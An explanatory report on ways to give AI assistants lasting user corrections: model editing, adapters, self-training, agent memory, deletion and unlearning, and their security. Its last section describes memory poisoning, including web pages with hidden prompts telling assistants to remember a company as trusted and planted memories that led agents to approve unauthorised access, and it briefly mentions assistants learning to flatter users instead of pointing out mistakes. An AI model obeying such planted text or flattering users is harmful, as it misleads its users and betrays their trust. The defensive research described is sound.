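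In early 2024, edited models broke down after relatively few corrections. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made up to 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another. Every edit had a different subject, so none contradicted another. With the editing method ROME, nearly every edit worked at first, but the model slowly forgot earlier ones and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model forget almost all the earlier ones and left it unable to accept new edits or do ordinary tasks. Gupta and colleagues call these "disabling edits". They moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did.

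Ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer didn't cause a sudden collapse, but it preserved earlier edits less well. At any time, the model retained only a handful of them.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse to repeated edits, which gradually distort the directions of input that a weight matrix responds to most strongly. A model's general abilities depend on these directions. The paper's remedy, REVIVE, removes the part of each update that would interfere with them.

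Newer editing methods keep working through many more edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them after 17,000 to 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. The table shows the percentage of edited facts that the model gave correctly in each of four collections.

| Method | ZsRE | FEVER | WikiBigEdit | UltraEditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 36.8 | 0.0 | 24.9 | 27.3 |
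| MEMIT (2023) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| AlphaEdit (2025) | 86.1 | 6.4 | 63.2 | 4.5 |
| UltraEdit (2025) | 90.1 | 95.4 | 79.6 | 85.7 |
| StableEdit (2026) | 90.6 | 97.9 | 81.2 | 88.9 |

MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can make many edits at once, left the model worse than if it had not been edited. AlphaEdit, which is meant to restrict changes to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, did well on one collection and failed on two. With StableEdit, the model still gave 72.4% of facts correctly after 500,000 edits.

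UltraEdit and StableEdit both keep running statistics on the changes that edits call for. Before each update, they subtract the average change so far and rescale what is left. This removes the direction that all the edits share, which in the worked example makes a hundred leaks add up to ten edits instead of one. The updates end up nearly at right angles to one another, and their size stays bounded. After 20,000 edits with StableEdit, Mistral-7B gave 78.9% of facts correctly. When Ma and colleagues removed the subtraction and rescaling, it gave 39.1%, the same as before any editing.

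They also found that the same later edits worked better when the model had gone through the earlier ones first, because the running statistics were more accurate by then.

These tests applied edits in groups of 100, which is easier than applying them one at a time. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits one at a time, which is closer to how a user gives corrections. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits. When the researchers applied all 10,000 together, the model kept working, which is consistent with the worked example.

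Liu and colleagues then derived an update that applies edits one at a time but produces the same matrix as applying them all together. It keeps a running sum calculated from all past keys, so each new edit takes the earlier ones into account. They also proved limits on how large the weights can grow. In the worst case, the weights grow in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier edits, and logarithmically if it protects earlier keys. With the new update, they stay below a fixed bound.

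On Qwen3-8B, the new method's success rate was 98.8% after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. An analyst who made five corrections every working day would need eight years to reach 10,000, so the number of edits is no longer the main obstacle.

The other scores are less encouraging. After 1,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to only 54.4% of reworded prompts and kept its original answer to 11.3% of unrelated ones. Both figures were slightly lower after 10,000 edits. On a second set of facts, the scores after 1,000 edits were higher, at 89.1% and 38.2%. A model can therefore avoid collapse even though many of its answers to unrelated prompts change.

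Edits that share a subject seem to reach a limit much sooner. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents a method for such edits and tests how well edited models follow instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40. Many personal corrections would have this problem, since "client report" could be the subject of most of the analyst's requests.

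*PersonaEdit* (Huang, Chen and Yen, 2026) edited one person's views into a model and tried to limit interference by making fewer edits. It grouped 300 survey questions that each of 30 people had answered by the activity they produced inside the model, then made only 200 edits per person, using questions typical of each group. Llama-3.1-8B predicted the person's other answers correctly 33.4% of the time without editing and 44.7% with it. Giving the model similar past answers and basic facts about the person as text worked equally well (44.6%), and combining this text with the edits reached 47.0%. Two hundred personal edits can therefore coexist in one model and still be useful, though predicting opinions is much easier than applying a conditional rule.

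### Whether adapters and self-distillation forget less

An adapter limits the damage because it leaves the original weights frozen and can change the model only through its thin matrices. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA adapters learn less from new material than full fine-tuning, but also forget less. Kongsilp writes that LoRA limits forgetting but doesn't remove it. All the corrections in one adapter share the same small set of weights, so a new correction can still overwrite an old one.

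The effect of training also depends on who wrote the reports the model trains on. If developers teach the "USD" rule with reports that somebody else wrote, training pushes the model towards everything in those reports, including their phrasing and section order. If the model writes the reports itself and training rewards only adding "USD", most of each report is already what the model would have written, so training has much less to change.

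In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) found that a model forgets less when trained by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts, than when fine-tuned on supplied answers. They also found that the amount of forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task from its original ones. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to where the model started.

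Self-distillation can use the model's own answers too. In SDPO's personalisation test, a model learned three preferences in turn without losing the earlier ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues also checked for wider damage after training four models on 14,000 real conversations. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no model's score fell by more than 0.1 points, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 62.5% to 63.3%. The answers in those conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this isn't a clean test of training on a model's own outputs. But copying the same answers did a great deal of harm, which suggests that the way SDPO uses an answer protects the model.

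*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) tested distillation on facts that arrived in five successive batches. The models' recall of earlier batches declined modestly and gradually as later ones arrived, and their MMLU scores didn't fall. A year of nightly training for one user would involve far more than five batches.

Another remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into each round of new training so that the model is penalised for forgetting them. Replay should suit personal corrections because one user has few of them. A developer could keep the analyst's corrections as text, generate fresh practice reports for each, and include those reports in every round. The developer could also train a new adapter from scratch on the whole list each time, which would be equivalent to making all the edits together. Either method takes more compute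 than training on the latest correction alone, and the corrections would be stored outside the weights as well as in them.

### A year of nightly training

None of these remedies helps if the new material is wrong. In Kongsilp's study of nightly training, models did worse the more failures they learned from. The study covers 127 simulated "lives" and follows some models for up to a year. In each life, a small model with an adapter attempts 30 new tasks a day, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt. A judge decides which attempts are good enough to learn from, and the adapter trains on them overnight. Each night also replays recent training examples, up to 150 in total.

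Most of the lives took place in a simulated online shop, where the model had to find and buy the product a user described. Regular tests on 50 unseen tasks gave a score from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the lives differed only in who judged the model's attempts.

| Judge | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's explicit verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
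| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

Models judged by the true outcome rose from a score of 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged themselves also improved in the first week, then lost most of what they had gained. To see whether they would recover, Kongsilp ran five models for a year that heard the user. Their average score rose from 15 to a peak of 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14, and was 5 after a year. A single model trained on true outcomes for a year stayed between 55 and 64 after the first two weeks.

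Better adapter designs didn't solve the problem. Kongsilp tried halving the learning rate every four days, and adding new adapters every two days while freezing the old ones. Scores for all the designs fell from 46–53 on day 7 to 26–38 on day 14.

Training mainly affected whether the models bought anything at all. Before training, they bought something in only 19% of the test tasks and mostly ran out of steps in the rest. After two weeks of training scored by the true outcome, they bought something in 99%, but their purchases matched the requests no better than before. The models that collapsed had stopped buying.

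Because self-judging failed, Kongsilp trained a separate small model to judge attempts by reading the user's reaction. In one version, the simulated users were polite about failure, and three of the five lives collapsed after the first night. Each of the three had learned from one to three failed attempts for which the user had thanked it. In one case, the user said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" after the model had bought nothing.

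The next version first checked whether the reaction clearly showed if the result was right or wrong. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the models trained on true outcomes. They then declined steadily to between 9 and 22 on day 60, even though at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. These models got only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the models trained on true outcomes. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but nobody has tested this, and in an earlier experiment models with even fewer lessons kept their gains for two weeks.

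The correlation between failures and final scores is partly circular, as Kongsilp acknowledges, because a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence because all the models started at about the same level. Among the 20 lives judged by a separate reader of reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or below. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

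Even correct lessons can do harm if too many of them cover the same kind of task. In a customer-service test, a model with 1.7 billion weights learned only from true successes, 72% of which were airline tasks. Its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it never practised. These figures are rough because they come from only three lives and small tests. An analyst who mostly corrects reports on enterprise clients might end up with an assistant that writes worse emails.

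These models had only 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, and a larger model may judge its own work better. The lessons were also whole attempts at tasks, whereas a personal correction is a rule the user has stated. A rule such as "Use QRR for enterprise clients" is much easier to interpret than a polite thank-you. But a system that learns from all of a user's reactions, as SDPO can, would have to interpret thank-yous as well. If an adapter trains on only a handful of lessons a night, one bad lesson can make up most of that training.

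### How errors multiply in a memory

Stored text can't overwrite a model's weights, so it can't cause this kind of forgetting. A list of fixed instructions becomes harder to follow as it grows, but deleting a line undoes the harm. A memory that an agent writes for itself is riskier, because the agent can save its own mistakes as notes.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how this could happen. Suppose the assistant can't find an enterprise client's QRR one day and uses annual figures instead. It then writes a lesson that annual figures are acceptable for enterprise clients, and follows it in its next ten reports. Later it reviews those reports, notices that they all use annual figures, and writes a new lesson that enterprise reports should use them. If the analyst deletes the first lesson, the ten reports and the second lesson remain. Wang and colleagues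 call this error reproduction.

They tested it with three open-weight models on three sets of tasks: household chores in a text-based world, online shopping, and simple science experiments. Each agent did ten rounds of 50 training tasks, adding to its memory as it went. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on tasks it hadn't practised. The table shows the average success rate after the last round, across all nine combinations of model and task set.

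| What the agent kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons, with the least useful ones regularly deleted | 46.7% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Records of past attempts, plus lessons | 49.3% |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Records, with lessons written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory was better than none on average, so the title overstates the problem. One of the exceptions was Llama-4-Scout on the science tasks, where an agent that kept both records and lessons succeeded 7.2% of the time, compared with 9.4% for an agent with no memory. The agent with memory also got worse in the later rounds.

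Storing lessons was usually worse than storing only a record of what had happened. Regular deletion didn't help, but the system that used it also differed in how it searched its memory and wrote its lessons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deletion.

The best design, which Wang and colleagues call Anti-Persistence, permanently stores only records of attempts and their outcomes. For each new task, it retrieves similar records and either gives them to the agent directly or uses them to write temporary advice, which can be actions to copy from successes, a general plan, or mistakes to avoid. It chooses among these options based on what has worked on similar tasks, and discards any advice afterwards. It also needed the fewest model calls on average, partly because it often skipped writing advice.

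The most direct evidence comes from a comparison in which agents wrote the same kinds of advice and either stored or discarded it. With Llama-4-Scout, agents succeeded on 26.7% of household tasks when they stored the advice and 54.7% when they discarded it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, discarding it raised success only from 92.7% to 96.0%. Stronger models may write better lessons or be better at ignoring bad ones.

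The evidence that errors reproduce is weaker. The researchers flagged a lesson as suspect if agents did worse on tasks where they had retrieved it. In most of the six settings they checked, lessons descended from a suspect lesson were more likely to be suspect too, by up to 55 percentage points. But a lesson could also be flagged because agents retrieved it for harder tasks. Anti-Persistence doesn't rule out reproduction, since bad advice can still affect the attempts that go into the records.

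In a separate test on 30 tasks, the researchers gave an agent lessons they knew to be right or wrong. The agent completed 23% of the tasks with no lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones. Correct lessons helped far more than wrong ones hurt, which is encouraging for storing user corrections, since most of them should be right.

These results seem to conflict with those of Vahdat and Vaezipoor, whose stored rules worked much better than excerpts from past sessions. This is probably because Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system mostly restated what a user had said, while Wang and colleagues' agents guessed at general lessons from their own successes and failures. The analyst's message about QRR is a record of something that happened, so an assistant can keep it permanently without risking this kind of error. The risk comes from what the assistant infers from the message. It would be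 safest to store the analyst's exact words beside any rule derived from them, as TellOnce does, and to write new versions of the rule from those words instead of from the assistant's own past reports.

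## How a correction is changed or withdrawn

A correction can go out of date, for example if the analyst's firm switches from QRR to annual figures. A client may leave and ask the firm to erase everything about it. The analyst may also move to a newer model and want to keep the corrections. How hard these changes are to make depends mostly on where the correction is stored.

| Where the correction is | Replacing it | Deleting it | Moving it to a new model |
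|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval memory | Edit the entry, or add a newer one that takes precedence | Delete the entry and every copy | Copy the text and test it |
| Fixed instructions | Edit the line | Delete the line | Copy the text and test it |
| Coded check | Edit the program and test it | Switch the program off | Usually nothing |
| The user's own adapter | Train it further, or train a new one | Train a new one without the correction | Train a new one |
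| Weights shared with other users | Train the model further | Retrain the model, or try an unlearning method | Train the new model |

### Replacing one rule with another

If the QRR rule is a line in an instruction file, the analyst can overwrite it. A coded check also has to change with the rule. If the analyst switches to euros and nobody edits the "USD" check, it will keep rejecting correct reports.

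Replacing a rule is harder when an assistant writes its own memory, because the new rule arrives as just another message. The system has to detect that "use annual figures from now on" concerns the same behaviour as the QRR rule. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's strongest system compares each new rule with the stored ones, and a later rule from the same person replaces the earlier one. It scored 97% on the DC-Bench scenarios about rules that change over time, though plain retrieval scored 81%.

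When two people disagree, the system keeps both rules and chooses between them at each request:

1. If the person asking gave one of the rules, that rule applies. The analyst gets QRR, and the colleague gets annual recurring revenue.
2. If somebody else asks, the rule with more corrections behind it applies.
3. If neither rule has more, the system uses neither.

The majority rule is questionable because it gives every correction equal weight, regardless of the authority of the person who made it. A junior colleague who complains three times could outvote a manager who complained once.

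Other systems keep both versions in memory and tell the model to use the newer one. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) numbered its facts in order and gave agents this instruction. Agents that relied on retrieval still failed when a question required combining several facts.

Old versions of a correction can mislead a model even when the new version is also in the context. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, repeatedly gave a variable a new value and then asked models for the current one. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 331 gave an earlier value. In a related test with conversations about preferences, the model's internal activity still contained information about the current value when it answered with an old one. A simple classifier that read this activity gave the current value an average probability of about 85%.

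Guo and colleagues trace the error to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier part of the context influences the next word. In a simplified model with one layer, the chance of repeating a value equals its share of the attention. If all the old values score equally, that share is:

share of the current value = eˢ / (eˢ + k)

Here k is the number of old values, and s is how much higher the current value scores than each of them. With s = 1, the current value gets 73% of the attention when there is one old value, but only 35% when there are five. The old values can therefore receive more attention in total than the current one, even though each scores lower.

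Newer models can find the current value in simple cases. With 256 old values in the context, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 answers, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. Even stronger models often fail when the history is complicated. When the context was a warehouse or software log with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Both got all 40 right when they received only the final state. The analyst's rules will never be that complicated, but the system can easily avoid the problem by keeping old versions in a history that the model doesn't read and putting only the current rule in the context.

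### Changes the user only implies

Suppose the analyst mentions that the firm has stopped publishing quarterly results. The QRR rule is probably out of date, but the analyst hasn't withdrawn it.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 400 changes of this kind. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall, but its results depended heavily on the type of question. For changes such as a move to another city, it recognised 92% when asked directly whether the old information still held. It took the change into account in 71% of ordinary requests, and in only 30% of requests that assumed nothing had changed. "Write the usual QRR summary" is a request of that last kind, although the analyst may really want QRR.

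Most of the memory systems in the test did worse than that, partly because they kept old and new entries side by side. When new information arrived, a system called LightMem found the related old entry in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that decides whether old entries need updating when it stores new information, and marks them as current, out of date, replaced or uncertain. The prototype raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But it scored only 32% to 43% on ordinary requests, so labelling an entry correctly doesn't ensure that the model acts on the label.

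*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on simulated conversations covering six months. One simulated user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she wants direct advice but never says so. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right answer from five options 52.8% of the time. This score makes the model look worse than it is, because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the conversation history. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so failure to update explains little of the difficulty.

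A smaller experiment gives better evidence of that failure. When Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised those scores by 22 and 11 points. Better search is unlikely to help, since users don't mention how they like advice when they talk about a promotion. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%.

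An assistant that too readily assumes a preference has changed would also make mistakes. Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks, before and after new experiences the participants had planned. Only 17.5% of the experiences were followed by large changes in at least two of the six preferences that the person had thought might be affected. Dropping the QRR rule at every hint of a change would probably be wrong more often than right. It would be better to ask, "Should I still use QRR?", because the analyst can answer briefly and the answer gives the assistant the kind of explicit statement that helped the models.

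Models don't reliably adjust to an uncertain or revised preference unprompted. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that models were good at choosing a suitable response from a list, whether a preference was settled, uncertain or revised. But when they wrote their own replies, they tended to act on the old preference regardless.

### Asking an assistant to forget

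An analyst who opens a memory and deletes the QRR entry knows that this entry is gone. Asking the system in conversation to delete it is much less reliable. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested 135 such requests on six memory systems, with up to three models each. No system fully satisfied more than 1.5% of the requests, and most satisfied none.

To meet this strict standard, a system had to have stored the information in the first place, stop revealing it even under trick questions, keep unrelated memories and still be able to learn similar facts. But many systems failed at the basic task too. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem0 correctly treated the information as gone in only 8.5% of direct questions. Most of the systems had no way to turn a request into a deletion, and the simplest one stored the request as another message. LangMem did delete information, including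 facts that nobody had asked it to remove, such as the user's street address.

Replacement worked much better. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value usually stayed in the store, and trick questions could bring it out. These tests used personal facts, but the difference between replacing a value and erasing it matters for corrections too. An analyst who only wants annual figures may not care that the old rule is still stored, but a client who has asked for erasure will. A memory may also store the same information three times, as an original message, an extracted fact and a summary.

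Users therefore need a way to see and delete entries themselves. In November 2026, Google began to roll out a page for this in its Gemini assistant. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that the page sorts what Gemini remembers into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit or remove details and see the history of changes. According to Google's support page, only adult subscribers in the US can use the feature, but Keverenge found it working in a browser on a free account outside the US. The categories seem designed for facts about a person, so a conditional rule about enterprise clients may not fit them well.

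Deleting an entry also can't undo training that has already used it. If a company has trained a shared model on the analyst's conversations, what the model learned from them stays in the weights.

### Removing a correction from weights

Researchers call the removal of something a model has learned "machine unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term should have a strict meaning. If D is all the training data and F is the part to remove, unlearning is exact when:

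Unlearn(Train(D), F) ≡ Train(D without F)

Because training involves chance, the symbol ≡ means that both procedures produce the same models with the same probabilities. The result must be a model that could have come from training without F. Learning to avoid mentioning QRR, which Yoon and colleagues would call suppression, isn't enough, because the original training may still affect the model's other answers.

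Deleting the analyst's whole adapter meets the strict definition, because the original model never changed. This holds only if the developers haven't also used the analyst's data to train something shared, such as a hypernetwork that generates everyone's adapters.

Removing only the QRR rule is harder, because all the corrections in an adapter use the same weights. The dependable method is to train a new adapter on the remaining corrections. That may take only seconds or minutes, but someone must have kept those corrections outside the weights. If a hypernetwork generates the adapter from a written profile, the analyst can delete the rule's line from the profile and regenerate the adapter in under a second.

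Withdrawing a model edit by subtracting its saved change can distort the edits made after it. In the worked example, two edits have keys that overlap by 0.3. Suppose the first edit stored the QRR rule and the second stored the "USD" rule. When the developer made the "USD" edit, 0.3 of the QRR edit had already leaked into the output for "USD", so the new edit included −0.3 to cancel the leak. Subtracting the QRR edit removes the leak but not the cancellation, so the output for "USD" becomes [−0.3, 1] instead of [0, 1].

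Replacing a trained correction also takes more training, as SDPO's model needed further interactions to reverse a preference. A good test should also check that the change leaves other preferences alone. *WASP* (2026), a method for updating weights as a user's history grows, includes such a test. The model first learns which film genres a user likes. New ratings then reverse some of those preferences, confirm others and don't cover the rest, and only the reversed ones should change. *WASP* also gives a reason to expect users' preferences to change. In two collections of users' writing, a person's recent texts predicted what they wrote next better than their oldest texts did. In one collection, the oldest texts were hardly better predictors than a stranger's.

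Removal is least reliable when the correction is in weights that many users share. Retraining a large model for one person would be far too expensive, so developers use approximate methods, and these often hide what the model learned without erasing it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on a model with 6 billion weights. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on the material it was meant to forget. One method reduced this to 58.2%, but a single round of training on the same material often brought scores back to around 77%. When removal requests came one after another, some settings permanently damaged the model's other abilities.

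Training on the deleted material is the easiest way to bring it back, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the same effect after training on loosely related or even unrelated material. In an earlier experiment that it cites, training on chemistry brought back business knowledge that had been removed. Training an assistant on new corrections every night could therefore bring back a withdrawn one.

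Compression can have a similar effect. Companies often store weights at lower precision to run a model more cheaply. *DurableUn* (Khan, 2026) found that 4-bit precision restored content that a model had seemed to forget, while 8-bit precision did not. None of the seven methods in the study combined thorough forgetting, a useful model and resistance to compression.

Most of this research concerns facts and passages of text, so trained habits may behave differently. Suppression may be enough for the analyst, who only wants QRR to stop appearing in reports, but it isn't enough for someone relying on the right to be forgotten in European law. That right is one of the main reasons companies receive deletion requests.

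### Moving corrections to a new model

An adapter works only with the model it was trained on. A pair of thin matrices built for a layer with 4,096 inputs won't fit one with 5,120. Even if the sizes match, the adapter's adjustments were fitted to the old model's internal activity, and the same activity may represent something else in the new one. Training a replacement requires a copy of the corrections or of the examples used to teach them.

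A coded check is the easiest to move to another model, because it examines only the finished output. The "USD" script doesn't depend on which model wrote the report, but a check that uses a language model as judge needs testing if the judge changes.

Text is easy to copy to another model, but it may not have the same effect there. Stored rules helped several different models in experiments by Vahdat and Vaezipoor and by Tablan and colleagues. But Vahdat and Vaezipoor warn that the best place to insert a rule can differ between models, and advise developers to test it again with each new generation.

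The software that manages a memory needs testing too, since it usually uses a model to select what to store. In Xie and colleagues' tests, LangMem could recall 92.0% of the target facts when it ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 50.4% on GPT-5.6 Luna and 21.9% on Qwen3-32B. An analyst who changed models without repeating the tests could start losing new corrections even if all the old ones were still stored.

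A change of model is also a good time to shorten the list. The analyst could run a few typical reports with and without each rule, and delete any rule that the new model follows without being told.

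## How each method can be manipulated

If the analyst can change an assistant's behaviour with a sentence, other people may be able to do so too. An outsider might plant a false correction, such as an instruction to recommend one company's software in every report. The analyst might also teach the assistant harmful habits, such as leaving bad news out of reports. Or the assistant might learn to seek the analyst's approval when it should point out a mistake.

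How far the damage spreads, and how easily anyone notices it, depends mostly on where the bad correction is.

| Where the bad correction is | Whom it affects | How long it lasts | How someone could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval memory | One user or team, when a search finds it | Until someone deletes the entry and any notes based on it | By reading the entries |
| Fixed instructions | Everyone whose assistant reads the file | Until someone changes the line | By reading the file or its history of changes |
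| Coded check | Everyone whose output goes through it | Until someone changes the program | By reading the program or looking at what it blocks |
| The user's own adapter | One user, possibly on every request | Until someone replaces the adapter | By testing the assistant's behaviour |
| Weights shared with other users | Every user | Until the developer retrains the model or restores an old version | By testing, or from complaints |

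Text is the easiest place to plant a bad correction, but also the easiest place to find one.

### Corrections the user never gave

Assistants read web pages, emails and documents as well as the user's messages, and all of this reaches the model as text in its context. The assistant can therefore save something from a web page to memory as if the user had asked for it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as the central security problem in writing memories, and considers whether systems check where text came from and who authorised it.

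Some companies already try to exploit this for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons contain hidden instructions for the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count doesn't measure how many assistants changed their recommendations. But an analyst who used one of these buttons might later get reports that favour that company and not know why.

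Memory software can also make a doubtful remark look reliable. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, casual remarks that an employee called Alice had been promoted to "admin". Both products rewrote every remark as a plain fact about her access rights. An agent that handled access requests then approved everything an admin could do, although Alice was only allowed to view files. Storing the original wording kept the remark tentative.

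How confidently a claim was worded affected the agents' decisions much more than its source did. When the memory described Alice as an admin without hedging, most of the five models wrongly approved about 81% of requests, even if the claim was attributed to an unnamed user. When it described her as "probably" an admin, they wrongly approved between 0% and 40%.

This can happen without an attacker. In another test, Alice really had been an admin but lost that status, and the memory was never updated. The agent wrongly approved 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Similarly, the analyst's memory could record "We may switch to annual figures next year" as "Uses annual figures".

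When Kwon labelled the planted entry in Mem0 as unverified, wrong approvals fell only from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. Telling the agents not to trust the memory eliminated wrong approvals, but the agents then refused to decide even when the memory was right. Three models made no mistakes when they could also check a staff directory. The directory was always correct in this test, so the result only shows that a reliable second source helps. Keeping the original wording protects honest remarks, but it doesn't stop an attacker from writing a confident lie.

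### Recording who said what

Asking the model where a memory came from isn't reliable. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models could distinguish their own text from a user's. They recognised their own text almost perfectly when the task required little memory, but lost this advantage after a delay. Having the software record the source when it saves the entry is safer.

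Even a simple record of who the assistant was talking to helps keep people's facts separate. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) combined ten long conversations in one memory, where some speakers shared a name. For questions about those speakers, 54.3% of prompts contained a fact from someone else's conversation. Filtering by the person the assistant was talking to reduced this to 30.1% without making the search miss more of the right facts. A team with two analysts called Sam would need at least this filter.

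Recording only an entry's author isn't enough, because an agent can summarise a web page and save the summary as its own note. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) attaches a cryptographic signature to each entry and records which earlier entries it drew on. If an entry descends from an outside source, the agent can still recall it but can't use it to justify a sensitive action, such as a payment. In scripted tests of three kinds of attack, signatures alone stopped one kind and the full system stopped all three. But the system has to estimate how much each earlier entry influenced a new one, so a missed link could make planted text look trustworthy.

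Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, avoids relying on that estimate:

1. The software labels each entry by how it arrived: from the user, a trusted tool, the agent or an outside source. The model has no say in the label.
2. Anything the agent derives from outside text keeps the outside label, however the agent rewords it.
3. An outside entry can't lead to a payment, a change of settings or the release of data unless two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that specific action.

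Louck compared this with other types of defence on eight models. The table shows how often planted text led to a harmful action, both when its source was obvious and when the attacker disguised it.

| Defence | Source obvious | Source disguised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging whether the content looks trustworthy | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing which entries a note came from | 0% | 47% |
| Controls within one session that assume the memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
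| Louck's method | 0% | 0% |

A defence could also let no attacks through by blocking everything, so Louck tested legitimate actions that trusted sources supported, and the new method allowed all of them. In a separate test, removing the rule that lets independent sources confirm an entry reduced successful tasks from 96% to 77%. Depending on the setting, judging content either let through 25.9% of the disguised attacks or blocked some legitimate actions, and it stopped every attack only when it blocked everything.

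Louck designed both the defence and the main test, although the method also stopped four attacks that other researchers published. The guarantee depends on correct labels. If attackers take over a trusted tool, their text gets a trusted label, so the method requires two sources.

The more serious limitation for personalised corrections is that the method controls only the assistant's actions, while most corrections change its answers. A planted memory could still make the assistant favour one supplier or use annual figures in a report. A memory for corrections therefore needs a stricter rule, under which only the user's own messages should create a lasting correction. The assistant should ask about anything else, for example, "This web page says to recommend Acme first. Do you want me to remember that?" These questions should be rare enough that the analyst reads them before clicking "yes".

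TellOnce requires every rule to quote the user, which provides some protection because a rule without a matching message would stand out. This protection would fail if the software treated a document the user had pasted into the chat as the user's own words.

Defences also affect ordinary use, when there is usually no attack. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four defences on five long conversations that contained nothing malicious. None caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Running all four together used 4.5% more tokens. But one defence, which used a model to judge whether each retrieved memory looked trustworthy, withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. A reviewer examined 50 of the withheld memories and found a good reason to withhold only two. If this defence sometimes withheld the QRR rule, the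 analyst would find that the assistant followed the rule inconsistently.

If developers train corrections in, they need to make these checks before training, because nobody can later tell which lessons in an adapter came from a web page.

### Who can edit the instructions

Fixed instructions avoid many of these problems as long as only people can write them. But anyone who can edit the file can change how the assistant behaves for everyone who shares it. For example, a colleague could change everyone's reports by replacing "QRR for enterprise clients" with "annual figures for all clients". Ranking instructions by source doesn't prevent this, because the application gives the altered line the same label as the original.

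A history of changes helps only if someone looks at it, and that gets harder as the file grows, particularly if colleagues edit it every week. Coding agents can often edit project files too, so an agent that has read planted text could write it into its own instructions, where it would affect every session. The agent should therefore need a person's approval to change that file.

Coded checks need at least as much protection, because they are programs. Someone who can edit the "USD" script might make it change the amounts as well as the labels. Removing a check can be just as harmful. If someone deletes the program that holds client emails for approval, the assistant may start sending them without approval, and nothing in the emails will show that a check is missing. These programs should be stored where neither the agent nor most of the team can change them.

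### Harmful corrections from the user

An outsider has to get a false correction past the system's defences, but a user's own corrections are correctly labelled as theirs. For example, the analyst might repeatedly praise reports that hide a weak quarter and complain about those that mention it. A method that learns from reactions would treat this like any other preference.

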